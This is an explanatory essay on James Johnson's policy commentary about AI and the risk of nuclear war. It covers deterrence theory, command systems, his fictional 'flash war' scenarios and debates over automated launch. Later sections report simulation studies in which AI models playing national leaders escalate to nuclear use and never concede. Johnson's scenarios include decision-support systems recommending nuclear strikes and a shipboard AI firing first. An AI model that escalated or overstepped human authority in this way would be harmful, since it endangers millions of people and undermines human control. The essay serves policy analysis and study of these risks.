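# James Johnson's Policy Commentary on AI and Nuclear Risk

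## Who James Johnson is and what he has written for policy readers

James Johnson is a scholar of strategic studies, the field concerned with how states threaten and use force, at the University of Aberdeen. He studies how artificial intelligence (AI) could affect relations between nuclear-armed states. Armed forces already use or are developing software that identifies targets, sorts through intelligence and recommends actions to commanders, and Johnson asks whether such tools make a crisis more likely to end in nuclear war. Much of his work is in books and academic journals, but since 2018 he has also written short pieces for military officers, officials and general readers.

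According to NSI's *AI and the Bomb* (2023), the record of a talk he gave for a US Joint Staff programme, Johnson speaks fluent Mandarin, holds a doctorate from the University of Leicester and worked in finance, mainly in China, before entering academia. His first book, published in 2018, was about US-China military relations under President Obama. He then held a postdoctoral fellowship at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in Monterey, California, and an assistant professorship at Dublin City University. While in Dublin he was also a non-resident fellow of the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point. By September 2021 he was a lecturer at Aberdeen, where he is now Senior Lecturer and Director of Strategic Studies.

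Johnson wrote three books on military AI during these years: *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (2021), *AI and the Bomb* (2023) and *The AI Commander* (2024). *AI and the Bomb* is the one that focuses on nuclear weapons. The reviewer in Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) called it "the most important book about preventing nuclear war" of recent years.

A fourth book, *Machines at the Brink*, is in progress. According to the Belfer Center's *James Johnson* page, it is about decision-support systems, software that assesses a situation and recommends actions to a person who decides. The page also describes him as a visiting scholar with the Project on Managing the Atom at the center, which is part of Harvard. Longview Philanthropy, a grant-making group, supports his research on the same question. His University of Aberdeen staff page also lists advisory work for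 the American and British defence ministries, NATO's nuclear policy group, and the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Dutch government launched in 2023. These roles suggest that officials listen to him, but they don't establish whether any government has changed a policy on his advice.

### The public pieces

Johnson first wrote about the AI arms race between China and the US. *China and the US are racing to develop AI weapons* (Johnson, 2018) appeared in The Conversation, a website where academics address general readers, and asked how the competition would affect the balance between the two powers. He feared that each country would build weapons that reflected its own assumptions about when to kill, and that mistrust between them would grow. The article did not discuss nuclear weapons. His second article there was *Is the US losing the artificial intelligence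 arms race?* (2019). In the same period he began writing about nuclear weapons, with a five-page paper for the 2019 nuclear series of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank.

On 31 January 2020, Johnson published *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons* in War on the Rocks, an American website on defence and foreign policy with many readers in government. He wrote it with Eleanor Krabill, then a master's student in Monterey. Johnson and Krabill (2020) asked how AI and cyberspace together might affect the security of nuclear systems. That May, the Modern War Institute published the first of four pieces by Johnson. It was about nuclear command and control "in the age of the algorithm".

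The Modern War Institute published the other three in 2021. *Rethinking Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (January) is about whether theories of deterrence that assume rational human leaders still hold once machines take part in a crisis. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (March) is about whether an outsider with AI tools could set two nuclear powers against each other. *Escalation to Nuclear War in the Digital Age* (October) is about whether AI makes it easier for a state to cross a rival's nuclear threshold without meaning to.

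On 13 September 2021, Johnson published *In the AI age, the world must work together* on the Aberdeen university blog. The post is still the quickest introduction to his thinking. Johnson (2021) sets aside *The Terminator* and argues that AI on its own changes little about nuclear stability. He expects AI to amplify what other new weapons are already doing: speeding up war, shortening the time leaders have to decide, and mixing nuclear forces with conventional ones. He also thinks that what states believe about a rival's AI may matter as much as what the AI can do.

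Most of these pieces condense longer work. The Modern War Institute's editors introduced all four pieces they published as versions of recent journal articles, and the blog post summarises an article from *The Washington Quarterly*. Johnson also reuses material. A story about hired hackers who plant a deepfake video of generals plotting a first strike appears in January 2020 and again, in much the same words, in March 2021. So there are a good deal fewer separate arguments than publications.

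Johnson returned to War on the Rocks on 29 July 2022 with the broadest version of his question, whether technologies like AI will increase the risk of nuclear war. In *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, Johnson (2022) examined the nuclear enterprise part by part, from early warning to missile guidance, and included a fictional "flash war" over Taiwan.

Johnson's busiest year for public commentary was 2023, when *AI and the Bomb* came out. On 12 April the European Leadership Network, a London-based group that works on European security, published his commentary on whether AI could, and should, replace human commanders. On 28 September War on the Rocks published another article by him, *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023). It asked how AI-enabled warfare might affect human psychology during a nuclear crisis, and drew on the economist Thomas Schelling's argument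 that states bargain at the brink by running risks that neither fully controls. On 11 October the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, hosted a virtual seminar with him. NTI's *Dr. James Johnson on How AI is Transforming Nuclear Deterrence* records his views on how AI will affect deterrence and how governments should respond. On 25 October he spoke to the Joint Staff programme about where AI would undermine deterrence and where it might help.

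Since then Johnson has written less for general readers and more for specialists. *Is there a Human in the Machine?* (Johnson, 2024), published in War on the Rocks on 30 May 2024, asks what happens when soldiers treat military AI as if it were a person. It is about troops and drones, but excessive trust in machines is also a recurring theme in his nuclear work. In April 2025 he wrote a ten-page policy note for the Global Commission, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Johnson, 2025), on how AI affects military escalation and strategic deterrence. His latest academic articles include one on generative AI in nuclear crises and one on the "stability–instability paradox", the idea that when neither side can win a nuclear war, both become more willing to risk smaller wars with each other. He presented the second article in a short piece for the British International Studies Association,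 *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare*.

Johnson's early articles are about what rival powers are building. Those from 2020 and 2021 focus on hackers, drones and forged videos. Since 2022, he has written more and more about the people who have to make decisions with advice from AI.

### Deterrence and second strike

The pieces take for granted a body of theory from the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* points out that this is odd, because states try to prevent war by threatening to use weapons that are too dangerous to use in one.

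The threat works only if the victim of an attack could still carry it out. If one state could destroy all of another's missiles in one attack, the weaker state's threat would be empty, and its rival might be tempted to strike in a bad enough crisis. The weaker state knows this, so it has a reason to fire early, before its missiles are destroyed. If enough of its weapons would survive, neither side has these reasons to strike first. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack "second-strike capability." They use "strategic stability" to mean that no nuclear-armed state sees an advantage in striking first or in racing to build more weapons.

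States protect their second strike by having many weapons, moving them, burying them under concrete and hiding them, above all in submarines. A modest gain in an attacker's ability to find and hit launchers can greatly increase its chance of destroying them all. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a state has 100 launchers and an attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. Few leaders would start a nuclear war on those odds. If the chance for each launcher rises to 99 per cent, the chance of destroying all 100 rises to about 37 per cent.

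Johnson worries that AI could aid counterforce, which means attacks on an enemy's weapons and command systems rather than its cities. In January 2021 he argued in a piece for the Modern War Institute that machine learning could make the hunt for submarines and mobile missiles faster, cheaper and more effective, though he has not claimed that the hunt has succeeded. A year earlier, he and Krabill had written that AI could not yet credibly threaten any state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. But a government that believes its missiles are exposed has a reason to fire them early, even if it is mistaken.

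Retaliation saves nobody once the first missiles have landed, so it is unclear why an attacker should expect it. This problem helps explain why so much of Johnson's writing is about psychology. He draws on McDermott and colleagues, who argue that the human desire for revenge makes leaders ready to strike back even when they gain nothing by it. If that is right, deterrence depends on what people expect other people to feel, and a machine placed between them could disrupt deterrence even if every missile stayed hidden.

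### Command systems

Missiles that survive an attack are of no use if nobody can order their launch. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the people, procedures and networks that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry launch orders. It has to meet two demands at once, which Johnson calls the "always-never" criteria in his March 2021 Modern War Institute article. The weapons must always be ready when a legitimate authority gives the order, and nobody must ever use them by accident or without authority.

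The demands conflict. A government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack can let submarine captains fire without fresh orders. That makes retaliation more certain, but it could also allow a captain who has misread events to start a war. Time pressure makes the choice harder. According to an open-source figure that Johnson and Krabill give, operators at the North American Aerospace Defense Command, which watches for missiles aimed at the United States and Canada, have less than three minutes to assess the first signs of an attack.

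All 100 launchers depend on the same few NC3 networks for orders, so an attacker who could disable those networks might not need to find the launchers. This undermines the earlier calculation, which assumed that each launcher's survival was independent of the others'. Many of the networks also serve conventional forces. This is an example of entanglement, in which nuclear and conventional forces share systems or locations, so that an attack on one threatens the other.

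### Three ways to a war nobody chose

Johnson is mostly concerned with nuclear wars that neither side sets out to fight, and he distinguishes inadvertent, accidental and catalytic routes to them.

Inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate act that crosses a line the actor did not know about or mean to cross. James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the example of one state breaking into another's computers to spy and the victim mistaking the intrusion for an attack. Entanglement makes such mistakes more dangerous. In *Escalation through Entanglement*, Acton treats strikes on early-warning systems as another trigger, since a state that loses its warning satellites in a conventional war may conclude that a nuclear strike is coming. Rivals may also draw the line in different places. According to Johnson and Krabill,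 Chinese analysts regard hacking China's NC3 as highly escalatory even when the hacker only wants information, while Russian analysts tend to think their own network is better insulated.

Accidental escalation happens when something breaks or someone errs, as in a malfunction, a false alarm or an unauthorised launch. The best-known near miss happened shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. A Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles in flight, at its highest level of confidence, as Nazir and Imtiaz recount in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the alarm to be false.

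A catalytic war is one that a third party sets off between two nuclear-armed states. During the Cold War, strategists feared that a small nuclear power might deliberately start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, but this never happened. Johnson's modern example, from the March 2021 Modern War Institute article, is a fake 2016 news story in which Israel threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter with a reminder that his country had nuclear weapons too. The Israeli defence ministry then said the story was fiction, and the matter ended there. The example is modest, since nobody moved a missile.

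Johnson does not always keep the categories apart. In the same article, he writes of a "motivated actor" sparking an "accidental" crisis, and he treats catalytic escalation as one kind of accident. The distinctions matter because these dangers do not all have the same remedy. Better sensors and stricter launch codes might stop another false alarm like Petrov's, but they would not help a government that has correctly detected a spy in its network and misjudged the spy's purpose.

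## How Johnson argues AI could lead to nuclear war

Johnson thinks AI will amplify an existing trend towards faster missiles, less time to decide, and nuclear and conventional forces that share satellites and networks. In 2020 he and Krabill described AI as a product of this trend, "not the cause or origin" of it, and he has kept to that view since. He doesn't expect a computer to decide to start a nuclear war.

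This claim is fairly modest and hard to test. Fast missiles and shared satellites would pose a risk even without AI, so the question is how much AI adds to it. Johnson doesn't estimate this. He describes several ways AI could increase the risk, some much better supported than others.

### Attacks on missiles and command systems

In 2022 Johnson described how AI might help a state find and destroy an enemy's hidden launchers. Autonomous drones could search places too dangerous for crewed craft, such as defended coasts and the deep sea. Software could sort through the results and other intelligence, and alert commanders when a mobile launcher moved. Aircraft with better onboard software could then evade air defences and hit the launcher with conventional weapons.

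A president who would never order a nuclear first strike might order a conventional one against the same launchers, and the victim would lose its deterrent either way. If nuclear and conventional missiles share a base, the attacker may not know which it is hitting. In his 2020 journal article *Artificial Intelligence*, Johnson argued that AI-enhanced conventional weapons would make this kind of inadvertent escalation more likely. But the side hiding its launchers can also use AI, for decoys and jamming, and Johnson does not show that the side searching for them gains more.

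Johnson and Krabill were more concerned with cyber attacks on NC3. Breaking into a well-guarded network usually takes a skilled team a lot of patient work. They expected machine learning to automate much of the search for weaknesses, so that less skilled attackers could attempt it. A submarine is hard to reach while submerged, but malware could get aboard when it docks for maintenance. An attacker might also corrupt the data used to train a warning system, planting errors that nobody notices until a crisis. In one of their fictional examples, a hacker makes a weapon's recognition software classify an airliner as a military target, and the human supervisors don't catch the mistake in time.

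The victim of an intrusion may also mistake spying for sabotage, as in Acton's example. Johnson and Krabill thought it almost impossible to identify the culprit in the few minutes available for a launch decision.

The evidence for this was thin when they wrote. They mentioned reports of successful attacks on early-warning systems, but the only hacks they described in detail were of cars, and they conceded that AI's effect on nuclear security was still "largely theoretical". AI tools for finding software flaws have improved greatly since January 2020, which strengthens the argument, though a launch network is still a much harder target than a car.

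### False beliefs and third parties

Johnson illustrated his 2021 point about rivals' beliefs with a swarm of drones, which might convince an enemy that it was there to disarm them even if it could not do so. His real-world example is China's seizure of an American underwater drone in 2016, which caused a diplomatic stand-off. China returned the drone within a week, so the case shows both that new machines in disputed waters can cause confusion and that two governments can clear it up.

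This argument is difficult to refute because it implies that AI is dangerous if it works and also if a rival wrongly thinks it works. But deterrence does depend on belief, so even a government that knows its own system is harmless has to find a way to show this before it can calm a rival.

An outsider could also deliberately create false beliefs. In his March 2021 article for the Modern War Institute, Johnson used the fake 2016 story about Israel and Pakistan to argue that catalytic war is becoming more plausible. In his view, a group with no nuclear weapons might now be able to start a nuclear war by manipulating what leaders see.

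Johnson sketched two scenarios in which AI could lead to nuclear war. In the first, a group attacks the networks of two rival states at once and convinces each that the other did it. In the second, someone floods social media with fake satellite images of one state's mobile launchers on the move, and a rival state, unable to check the images in time, strikes first. Johnson granted that the second scenario could end differently if software exposed the fake or the accused state reassured its rival through a private channel.

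Nothing in Johnson's account suggests that AI played a part in the 2016 incident. A government with its own satellites and radars could also check them before ordering a launch. The risk is greater for states that have few sensors or whose sensors have also been hacked.

### The benefits Johnson grants

Johnson acknowledges that AI could also reduce the risk of nuclear war in several ways. In 2022 he wrote that it could give commanders a clearer picture of events and more time to decide, the opposite of what he fears most. Software that detects unusual network activity could protect nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems from hackers. Missiles and drones that can navigate without a radio link would be harder to jam. Drones that can stay out for long periods might survive an attack, making a government less afraid of losing all its forces in a single strike. Johnson also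 accepts that AI might strengthen a state's second-strike capability.

Johnson is still pessimistic overall, partly because the same tools can serve an attacker. Software that warns of a rival's launch preparations also helps a commander strike before they are complete. He and Krabill also argued that better intelligence would calm a crisis only if both sides had it, trusted it and meant no harm, which they thought unlikely. In a 2024 journal article on the stability–instability paradox, Johnson borrowed an analogy from the political scientist Robert Jervis, in which better brakes don't make a game of chicken safer because the drivers go faster until the game is as frightening as before.

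The analogy fits leaders who take risks on purpose, but not false alarms, which nobody wants and which a better sensor should help prevent.

The last footnote of Johnson's 2025 policy note cites a counterargument to the view that AI-enabled weapons are "necessarily" destabilising, a 2021 article by Andrew Futter and Benjamin Zala on strategic non-nuclear weapons. Johnson doesn't reply to it there, and his own list of AI's benefits gives it some force. If AI hides submarines as well as it finds them, or catches more false alarms than it causes, its overall effect could be stabilising or destabilising, and could differ from one pair of rivals to another.

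### The 2025 flash war

Johnson's 2022 article combines several of these dangers in a story about a war over Taiwan in 2025. In the story, the United States and China have both rushed decision-support systems into service before finishing testing. The American system is called SPRS and the Chinese one SIAS.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:30 | A Taiwanese coastguard boat collides with and sinks a Chinese unmanned vessel on a reconnaissance mission in Taiwan's waters |
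| 06:50 | Bots, deepfakes and false-flag operations push the crisis past the threshold that Beijing had set |
| 07:15 | Hackers target American and Taiwanese military networks, and China's mobile nuclear launchers make suspicious movements |
| 07:20 | SPRS recommends a powerful show of force |
| 07:25 | The White House approves a flight by an autonomous bomber over the strait |
| 07:35 | SIAS reports heavier message traffic between the US Pacific command and the Pentagon |
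| 07:40 | SIAS raises its assessment of the threat of an American first strike |
| 07:45 | SIAS recommends limited conventional strikes on American forces, including the base on Guam |
| 07:50 | Chinese military leaders approve the strikes |
| 07:55 | SPRS warns of the attack and recommends a limited nuclear strike |

A nuclear exchange follows and millions of people die. Only 85 minutes separate the collision from the nuclear recommendation.

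In this scenario, the White House approves the bomber flight and Chinese commanders approve the strikes, each within five minutes of the software's advice, so no machine launches an attack on its own authority. The war depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and on a feedback loop between the two systems, but not on either one malfunctioning. SPRS recommends a show of force, and within ten minutes of its approval SIAS reports a rise in American communications and treats it as a sign of attack.

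Johnson's timeline omits the most important decision. His opening sentence states that leaders in Beijing and Washington authorised the nuclear exchange, but the timeline stops at the recommendation. He never explains why a president would accept it when other responses were available. He also doesn't explain how SPRS, which the United States brought into service to help with logistics, cyber operations, space and energy management, came to advise on nuclear strikes.

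The story also contains plainer mistakes. President Tsai Ing-wen wins a third term in 2024, but Taiwan's two-term limit barred her from standing, and Lai Ching-te won that election. The dates are also inconsistent, since the leaders authorise the exchange on 12 December 2025, but the collision happens on 14 June and the whole war lasts a few hours. These mistakes don't break the causal chain, but they suggest that nobody checked the story as closely as one would check evidence.

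### The 2030 versions

In his 2024 article, Johnson moved the same timeline to 2030. He replaced Tsai with Lai but kept the gap between June and December. He also put a Taiwanese presidential election in early 2030, although the four-year cycle has elections in 2028 and 2032.

The 2025 policy note changed the scenario more. It keeps the collision, but the war now takes 48 hours, and the systems reacting to each other belong to China and Taiwan. Chinese software recommends drone flights and the mobilisation of missile defences, and Taiwan's systems automatically deploy coastal missile batteries in response. Human operators can't keep up. The scenario ends in "a limited nuclear exchange", but Taiwan has no nuclear weapons and Johnson doesn't bring the United States into this version, so it is unclear who exchanges nuclear strikes with China.

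The longer timescale also weakens the point about speed. Leaders may have no chance to talk in 85 minutes, but in two days they can telephone each other, so Johnson has to add that both sides neglect diplomacy.

The note's second scenario, "Operation Island Freedom", starts with a planned Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The AI system on an American warship mistakes a swarm of Chinese reconnaissance drones for an attack and fires first, destroying several of them. Chinese software then recommends retaliation, including a limited nuclear demonstration, and the retaliation goes ahead before human operators fully understand the situation.

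In the 2024 version of Island Freedom, the Chinese drones move first, attacking an American aircraft carrier while low on power and out of contact with their controllers. The Pentagon then authorises a conventional strike on the naval base at Hainan, where China keeps its nuclear-armed submarines. Beijing takes this as an attack on its deterrent, so it hits American bases in Japan and Guam and sets off a nuclear device high above the sea near Hawaii. This is the most convincing of Johnson's scenarios, because China has a clear motive for using a nuclear weapon. It relies more on entanglement than on AI, since Beijing would have interpreted a strike on Hainan by a crewed bomber the same way.

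### What a made-up war can show

Johnson defends the use of fiction in the 2024 article. Nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and no two nuclear powers have fought a war with AI on both sides, so there is hardly any data. He wants his scenarios to "illustrate and test" assumptions, and says they are not predictions. He mainly challenges the belief that small wars between nuclear powers will stay small because neither side could win a big one.

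A story is useful for this because the writer has to say who receives which message and when, and the reader can look for the moment at which someone might have stopped. In the flash war, the reader also has to consider what the humans approving each step would know and how long they would have, which a general assurance of human approval leaves out.

Johnson acknowledges that such fiction relies on "non-falsifiable hypotheses", that it can be contrived, and that authors tend to treat new technology as magic. He still claims that his scenarios support the view that small wars always carry some risk of nuclear escalation, but they can't, because he chose how they end. One of the starting assumptions in the 2024 flash war is that both powers have put AI for strategic decisions into their NC3 networks. An equally plausible version could have the White House ignore SPRS and call Beijing.

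A detailed scenario can also mislead, because a long chain of events feels more real than a short one even though each extra step makes the whole less likely. If a war required six steps and each had an independent 50 per cent chance (an invented figure), the chance of all six would be under 2 per cent.

The policy note also cites a Taiwan wargame, which isn't fiction in the same sense. In the game, held at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, escalation could quickly get out of hand as each side crossed red lines it didn't know about. But the players were people, so the game shows that a Taiwan crisis is dangerous, not what AI would add.

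### The King's College London simulations

Researchers can now put AI models into an invented crisis and record what they choose. In *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Payne named Johnson's *AI and the Bomb* among the works that had to theorise about machine reasoning because data on it did not exist.

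On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved simultaneously. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that raised the chosen action by one to three steps.

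Payne uses the figure that drew attention, 95 per cent, for two different things. In one place it is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and threats, and in another it is the share with at least some tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller weapons on military targets. The second figure may be too high because Payne counts every action from "limited nuclear use" upwards, including two steps that are threats against cities or final warnings. A model that jumped straight to a threat could count as having used a weapon. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents raised GPT-5.2's action from a lower step the other two times.

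The rules encouraged escalation, because the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. In one scenario, the models were told that failure to strike first meant "certain destruction". Even so, some of the behaviour is worrying. The models never used any of the eight concessions available to them, even when they were losing. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

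The deadlines behind that last result set the turn on which the loser would lose for good. They did not shorten the model's time to think, so the result supports Johnson's fear of time pressure less than it seems to. The models also played the leaders, while SPRS and SIAS only advise them. Payne warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistics.

Two later studies suggest that models' nuclear decisions depend heavily on the set-up. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to advise real states, which is closer to the job of a decision-support system. Across 76 escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, and no model recommended use more than 1.9 per cent of the time. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, used a game in which a nuclear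 launch always won and the enemy could not retaliate. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs with an English prompt and 17 per cent with a Japanese one. Five other models launched nearly every time in any language.

So the 95 per cent figure does not estimate how often AI advice would lead to nuclear use in a real crisis. Jensen and colleagues' finding about consistency may be more useful for Johnson's argument. They put each question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. A leader with five minutes to approve a recommendation would probably see only one answer.

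## Whether humans should keep the launch decision, and whether that is enough

Johnson wants people to keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons. In September 2023, he set out the argument for automatic retaliation before rejecting it. The argument rests on what Schelling called a "little black box", a device that would answer an attack with nuclear weapons and that nobody could call back. An attacker may hope that its victim, with nothing left to save, will give up instead of firing. The box removes that hope because its owner commits in advance to retaliating and cannot back out. Telling the enemy exactly what sets off the box also leaves less to misread. Johnson quotes the line that the more automatic the response, "the less incentive the enemy has to test my intentions".

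The nearest real example is Perimetr, a Soviet system known in the West as Dead Hand. Johnson calls it automated and mentions media reports that it now uses AI, but it was less automatic than Schelling's box because a person still had to take the last step. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how it worked. Once someone had switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one and then found no working link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Russia may still run some form of it.

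Johnson's main objection is that leaders could not step back from war if nobody could stop the box. War would follow "if the right (or wrong) combination comes up on any given day", whatever the leaders on both sides wanted by then. An enemy might also disable the box with a cyber attack, a drone swarm or corrupted data, so that it did nothing after a real attack, or someone might feed it false signals, so that it launched when there had been no attack.

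The danger of a false trigger depends on what the trigger is. Perimetr needed a nuclear explosion and a dead link to Moscow, so a faulty satellite warning like the one Petrov received in 1983 could not have set it off. A machine that fired on warning alone could launch on a similar false alarm, with no one like Petrov to question it. A Perimetr-type system could arguably even calm a crisis, since a government sure it can retaliate later has less reason to fire on a doubtful alarm.

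His other objection comes from just war theory, which requires that a proper authority make the decision to go to war. Johnson argues that a fully automated launch breaks this rule and so is illegitimate in principle. He doesn't consider the reply that the leader who switches the machine on has already made the decision. But that leader would be authorising a war without knowing how it would start or whether it could still be stopped, which weakens the reply.

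Johnson grants the box one further advantage. If the danger comes from a machine that neither side controls, backing down looks less like a failure of nerve, so it may do a leader less harm. But he concludes that the risks rule out any likely gain in bargaining.

### Automated threats and British MPs

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) have since tested whether automating the launch decision offers any advantage. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, published in War on the Rocks in August, they argue that automation could make nuclear threats more effective, including threats by an aggressor. A nuclear-armed enemy can easily doubt a human leader's threat, since carrying it out would invite destruction. A computer does not factor in that risk unless someone has programmed it to.

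They ran three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version he keeps control of the launch, and in the other he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack.

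The first survey, in September 2023, had 800 participants. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher, on average, than the others did. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the others. The wording may have contributed to these differences, because it stressed that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that line for a second survey, of about 1,060 people in February 2024, and for a third survey, in October 2024, of 117 Members of Parliament, who each read both versions.

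In their August article, Schwartz and Horowitz report that automation made members of the public over 13 points more likely to believe Russia would launch, and made MPs nine points more likely to support backing down. But MPs did not, on average, find the automated threat more believable, which does not fit well with the theory that automation strengthens a threat by making it more believable. They suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with the system making the decision, and that some preferred not to find out whether it would launch.

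Whether a threat is automated may also matter less than whether it explicitly mentions nuclear weapons. An earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), also included a vague warning from Putin that did not mention them. In the first sample, 35 per cent of those who read this warning thought Russia was more likely than not to use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 per cent of those who read an explicit nuclear threat, automated or not.

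Participants in the surveys also learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and those given the automated version of the first survey learned that the system was on. A real government would have to judge such claims for itself, since no state would hand over its source code to prove them and any state could bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz accept this but argue that a threat can work even if the target only half believes it.

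They still want NATO countries to keep humans in charge, threaten sanctions against any state that builds an automatic launch system, and pursue a binding ban on such systems. They concede that compliance with a ban would be very hard to verify. They also recommend stronger second-strike forces, so that fewer states fear losing their whole arsenal in a single attack, and wargames to prepare for an automated threat.

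Their findings make Johnson's conclusion a little too simple. The benefit is modest, and the evidence for it comes from people imagining a crisis with nothing at stake. Still, a leader who was losing a war might think the benefit worth the risk. Restraint by careful governments would not remove that temptation.

### Why approval may not be enough

With a human in the loop, a machine cannot complete an action until a person approves it. In the flash war scenario, this rule holds at every step shown, but the war still happens. Johnson attributes this partly to people and partly to where the advice enters the process.

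In his September 2023 article, Johnson gives three reasons for automation bias. People may assume a computer's answer rests on hard science. They may think the machine works at a speed and complexity beyond them, so checking it seems pointless. Or they may fear it will outsmart or overrule them. He also describes the "illusion of control", which makes leaders too confident that they can manage events. Leaders also tend to see an enemy as more centralised and disciplined than it is, so they may read an accident or a local commander's mistake as an order from the top.

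A crisis makes all of this worse. Leaders are short of sleep and receive a lot of ambiguous information. They also have to convey a difficult message, that they will fight if they must but will hold fire for now. Johnson thinks such signals are the first thing to get lost when machines speed up the exchange. He accepts that AI could ease the mental load on tired people, but doubts that it would make them ask for more opinions.

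The leader's approval also comes only at the end of a long process. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* lists five functions of nuclear command and control: managing forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding and directing the forces. A rule requiring human approval covers only the decision, so software could still sort the warnings that reach a president and help draft the options. A president who rejects the recommended option will usually pick another from the same list.

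A real case of this comes from the Soviet Union, which built a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggression. Schwartz and Horowitz write that this bias contributed to the scare of 1983, when Moscow put nuclear forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. Because VRYAN could not launch anything itself, the case is better evidence for Johnson's argument than his own scenarios are, although the officials' choice of data contributed as much to the problem as the program did.

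Petrov did not believe his machine, which is evidence that people do not always defer to automation. Automation bias is a tendency, and nobody knows how strong it would be in a person deciding whether to start a nuclear war. But Petrov had reason to think his system was unreliable. People would trust a more reliable system more, so its rare mistakes would be harder to catch.

This also bears on Johnson's point about proper authority. In a later article, *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, Johnson warns that over-reliance on decision-support systems can undermine human moral agency. If legitimate authority means that a responsible person has judged the case, someone who hurriedly approves a machine's recommendation may not be exercising it.

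### Whether leaders would listen to a machine

Peter W. Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, thinks much of this worry is misplaced. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer, 2026), published in June on the website AI Frontiers, he argues that no government is likely to delegate the launch decision to AI. There is no data from past nuclear wars to train a system on, and an enemy could manipulate the inputs. American law calls for a human in the loop, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 to keep one.

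His main argument is that political leaders trust their own judgement and would not let a computer choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone start a nuclear war. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. China's rules reserve the authority to launch for the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party. Singer cites a study of over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions, though a state might not advertise such a request.

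He also argues that armed forces don't need AI for this. In a conventional war, they need it to find moving targets, check whether a strike hit them and strike again, whereas nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets chosen in advance. American practice fits this account so far. Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

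Singer and Johnson disagree less about delegation than they appear to. To support his case, Singer quotes an unnamed study for the claim that nuclear command has long had "automation but not autonomy". The quoted sentence is almost identical to one in Johnson's July 2022 article. But Johnson went on to call the consensus against delegation "fragile" and to ask whether it would survive if states saw an advantage in moving first.

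They agree on human error too. Singer expects hypersonic weapons, which use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors, to cut decision time from roughly 15–30 minutes to under ten. People under that pressure tend to settle on the first idea proposed. He points to the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which American officials proposed some of their most dangerous options in the first days and had time to drop them. He also uses the phrase "Flash War". Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, make a similar case and add that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information.

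Singer and Johnson disagree about AI advice. Singer thinks it very unlikely that a leader weighing a nuclear strike would even consult an AI, and says that none would blindly follow one against their own judgement. But automation bias can affect even a president who sincerely uses his own judgement, because he can still rely on a threat assessment that software produced hours earlier. A confident president may be especially glad of a machine that agrees with him. The American command responsible for nuclear forces also plans to use AI for more than office work. Its commander, General Anthony Cotton, told the Senate in 2025 that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", with humans keeping authority, as quoted by Peters (2026) in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*.

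Singer makes a persuasive case that machines won't control nuclear launches, at least in the states he discusses, but a much less persuasive one that leaders will decide without advice from machines.

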